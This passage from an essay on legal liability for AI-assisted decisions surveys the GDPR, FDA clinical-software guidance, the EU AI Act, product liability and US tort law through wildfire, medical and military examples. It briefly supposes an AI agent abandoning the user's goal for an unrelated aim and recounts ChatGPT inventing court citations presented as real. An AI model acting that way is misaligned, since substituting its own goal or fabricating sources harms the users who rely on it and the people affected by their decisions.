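The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, since most people could not understand either. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, much as an inquiry could rerun the wildfire software with a corrected loading time. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information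 to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

The words "actually applied" are a problem for anyone who relies on a language model's own account of its reasons, because that account may not match how the model produced its output. An explanation that arrives weeks later helps a patient complain about being refused a bed, but it comes too late to get them one.

### Advice that nobody has time to review

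American medical regulation takes account of how much time clinicians have to decide. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. In *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued on 29 January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time for the review. Such software therefore remains a medical device. The FDA adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations.

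The guidance isn't binding, but its examples show how the FDA interprets the rules. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but the rules apply if the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain can avoid them, but not if the pain comes from an injury that may need immediate treatment. Sepsis alarms are devices, and so is software that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. Software that made the trauma experiment's recommendations on transfusion and brain surgery would almost certainly be a device too.

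The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the FDA has held this position since 2022, only moving it from one criterion to another, and still hasn't specified when a decision is time-critical. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) warns that the term could cover many kinds of care. The examples give only a rough range. A 24-hour prediction is regulated, while an estimate of death within 90 days of a lung transplant can be unregulated. But how far ahead software predicts is a poor measure of how long a doctor has to review the prediction. A doctor may have an hour to check a 24-hour warning, and a trauma team may have 30 seconds.

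The test also concerns the maker's intended use. A company could sell a tool for decisions that aren't urgent, and an emergency department could then use it for urgent ones. The FDA can look beyond the label to establish intended use, but the hospital would meanwhile be relying on software that nobody had reviewed for urgent decisions.

If an AI system counts as a medical device, its manufacturer usually needs the FDA's permission before selling it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full premarket approval blocks many state-law injury claims against the manufacturer, which can leave patients with only the doctor and the hospital to sue. Most AI devices reach the market through a less demanding review, which gives the manufacturer much weaker protection.

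### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone gets hurt, and the strictest apply to "high-risk" systems. According to *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, an article from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), these include software that classifies emergency calls, dispatches first responders, sets dispatch priorities or triages emergency patients. Safety components in critical infrastructure also count, and EENA's *EU AI Act Webinar Slides* list road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity.

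If the wildfire town were in the EU, the software that sends out fire crews would be high-risk. The planner that recommends River Road is harder to classify, because it chooses a road for residents rather than dispatching responders. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a section on emergency calls and dispatch but are not final.

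An agent that controls the traffic lights could be a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed that term. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The provider determines that purpose, and the regulation's preamble excludes systems that only improve efficiency or convenience. Selling the agent as a tool for reducing congestion shouldn't by itself keep it out of the high-risk category, because a failure during an evacuation can send people into the fire.

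The provider of a high-risk system must design it to record events automatically (Article 12) and to let people oversee it effectively (Article 14). Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system, here the fire authority, is the *deployer*. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

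SAPEA disagreed with Sharma and Pursiainen about whether the Act allows full automation of high-risk tasks. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but it doesn't require them to approve each output, except under a special rule on biometric identification. Full automation therefore seems to be allowed if someone can still intervene. The article sets no minimum time for doing so. A lawyer could argue that oversight isn't "effective" if nobody has time to carry it out, but no court has ruled on this.

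The logging duty also doesn't clearly require a record of what the contractor's screen showed or why the commander accepted the plan. The authority may delete the log after six months unless another law requires keeping it longer, so the log could be gone by the time an inquiry opens in the seventh month.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates are now:

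- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as emergency dispatch software and safety components in critical infrastructure;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices;
- 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities.

Other older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to the preamble, if one unit was on the market before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A private ambulance company might therefore buy dispatch software in 2029 that never has to meet the high-risk rules, provided it wasn't intended for public authorities.

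Parts of the Act already apply despite the postponement. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that national authorities gained their enforcement powers in August 2026, and that organisations already have to support their staff's AI literacy. The July regulation weakened that duty, so organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Until December 2027, giving a commander two hours of training may be enough to satisfy the Act.

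The Act mostly does not apply directly to aviation. The July regulation requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. A new collision avoidance system that counted as AI would therefore have to satisfy the aviation regulator, which already tests such systems.

### Defective software and missing evidence

The families of the four care-home residents could seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, since a fine under the AI Act would not compensate them. National parliaments have to turn the directive into law by 9 December 2026. It covers products, explicitly including software, that reach the market after that date. Claims about older software stay under the 1985 rules.

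Product liability is *strict*, which means that the families don't have to prove carelessness, only that the software was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use. A planner that badly underestimates how long a care home takes to evacuate would probably count as defective.

Without access to the software, families could find this hard to prove. Under the directive, if they can make a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. From December 2027, a breach of the AI Act could therefore help a family win compensation.

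The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, as long as the claimant shows that what the court presumes is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In the wildfire, the families could still win if they could show that the loading estimate was wrong and that the care home came last, but not how one led to the other inside the model.

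The manufacturer also can't reduce the families' compensation by blaming the commander for approving the plan. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause the damage, the manufacturer owes the full amount and has to seek any contribution from the other party afterwards. The contractor that removed the warning could also face a claim if a court treated the removal as a substantial change to the product.

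This partly answers the philosophers' worry about harm that is nobody's fault, because a manufacturer can owe compensation without deserving blame. But the manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A pattern in training data that no reasonable test would reveal might qualify. Member states may remove this defence, so the families' chances of compensation could depend on which country the valley is in.

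Claims against the fire authority depend on national law, because the authority used the software but didn't make it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### An agent that follows a person's goal

In the United States, injury claims mostly come under *tort law*, which judges developed for disputes between people. Yao argues that tort law's existing rules can handle AI agents, because courts have long divided responsibility among people who work together.

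Yao compares an agent that is given a goal to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, but someone who also controls the methods is an employer and is liable. Heyneman asked for a speaking slot or meetings in Davos but didn't choose whom the agent wrote to or what it offered. Yao would therefore look first to the companies that built or supplied the agent, which could have set a spending limit or required confirmation. Heyneman would bear more of the loss if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts.

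A different rule would apply if the log showed that the agent had pursued an aim unconnected to Davos. Employers aren't liable when an employee abandons the job for private business, which lawyers call a *frolic*. Yao would treat an agent that replaces the user's goal the same way, and hold its developer strictly liable for defective design. Because this depends on the log, Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging if records are missing.

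A client can escape liability for a human contractor partly because the victim can sue the contractor instead. This weakens the comparison between contractors and AI agents, because an AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it. Yao therefore puts the developer in the agent's place, but courts don't have to accept that step, and Yao acknowledges that the framework is untested against real judgments.

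American courts also often refuse to let clients escape liability when the work they hand over is inherently dangerous. If agents sent 150 people up Ridge Road, the fire authority could hardly rely on the contractor rule, but it might still be immune. California, for example, gives public bodies and their employees immunity from most claims for injuries caused in fighting fires, and this or a related immunity might cover an evacuation. The software company would then be the obvious defendant.

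That company couldn't defend itself in California by arguing that the agent acted on its own. AB 316, a state law approved in October 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence. The law doesn't settle who is liable, because the company can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the change of road, that something else caused the deaths or that the town was at fault.

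### A person who follows an AI's plan

When the AI supplies the plan and a person carries it out, Yao compares the AI to a specialist consultant. A professional who relies on a consultant has a duty to *cross-examine* the advice by using independent judgement and questioning anything obviously wrong, and may share the liability if they don't. But if the consultant hid how uncertain the advice was, liability moves back to the consultant for *negligent misrepresentation*, which means carelessly giving false information that someone else reasonably relies on.

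Yao's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief that cited court opinions ChatGPT had invented. They kept defending the citations after others questioned whether the cases existed, and the judge sanctioned them. Yao argues that their liability depends on what the software displayed. If it displayed a warning that the citations were unverified and should be checked in a legal database, the lawyers are mainly at fault. If it presented the invented cases as real without any warning, the developer may be liable too.

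Yao's test depends on whether a person had the information needed to judge the advice, with little regard for whether they had time to use it. The lawyers could have looked up the cases in an afternoon, but a commander who gets an accurate confidence score and a source with every estimate might still have time to check only a few. The liability stays with the user because the developer has formally disclosed everything. American negligence law is somewhat more lenient, because courts judge people in a sudden emergency by what a reasonable person would do under the same pressure.

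The care-home plan is an easier case, because the contractor left the developer's warning off the screen. On Yao's reasoning, much of the liability should move to the contractor, since the commander couldn't question a limit that wasn't displayed. Yao cites a misrepresentation rule that covers financial loss, but a related rule covers physical harm, including harm to third parties such as the residents.

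Yao proposes requiring developers to show confidence estimates, sources and gaps in the training data whenever someone might rely on a recommendation, but admits that such displays may overload users. In an emergency, the displays could protect the developer in court while making the commander's decision worse.

### The use of force

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and ordinary tort claims rarely succeed against armed forces at war. The main rule about superiors is *command responsibility*. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States hasn't joined the court, but in 1946 its Supreme Court let stand a Japanese general's conviction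 on a similar basis.

This doctrine is hard to apply when software recommends the target, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and software can't commit one. A commander who deliberately attacks civilians is directly guilty, but an honest mistake about a target is generally not a war crime, even if it was careless. The law of war still requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and a state can be responsible for its forces' failure to do so even if no individual committed a crime.

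For Minab, the alleged bypassing of database warnings could therefore matter more than the AI's role. Someone who trusted an outdated file probably committed no crime. If officers knew of the warnings and ignored them, a prosecutor could argue that they were reckless, though international courts have disagreed on whether recklessness is enough for a conviction.

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which sets American policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. The directive concerns weapon systems, whereas Maven helps staff to plan attacks, so whether it applies to a list of recommended targets is open to argument. An officer who approved the list after 20 seconds might comply with the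 directive while exercising very little judgement.

### Who is left exposed

These laws have different purposes, and the commander's approval carries different weight in each.

| Law | Mainly exposed | Effect of a human's approval |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The firm that calculates the score, and the organisation that uses it | Little, if people nearly always follow the score |
| FDA device rules | The manufacturer | None, if the clinician has no time to review the advice |
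| EU AI Act | The provider, and the deployer | Not enough without competence and authority |
| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer | Doesn't reduce the victims' claim |
| US tort law, as Yao applies it | The developer, or the user who ignored clear warnings | Often decisive |
| Command responsibility | The commander | Depends on what the commander knew and whether there was a crime |

None of these rules makes the software itself responsible, but under all except the military rules, the company behind it can be held liable. The rules also give companies a reason to keep good records. A manufacturer that can't produce them may lose a product liability case in Europe, and Yao proposes that American courts treat missing logs similarly.

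Under the civil rules, a fire commander is fairly unlikely to pay compensation personally, since employers normally pay for mistakes their staff make at work. Discipline and criminal charges are the greater personal risk, and they don't always fall on the person nearest the controls. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide over the Überlingen collision. Three were managers, who received suspended prison sentences. They had not been at the controller's workstation that night, but they could have stopped the practice of leaving one person alone there.
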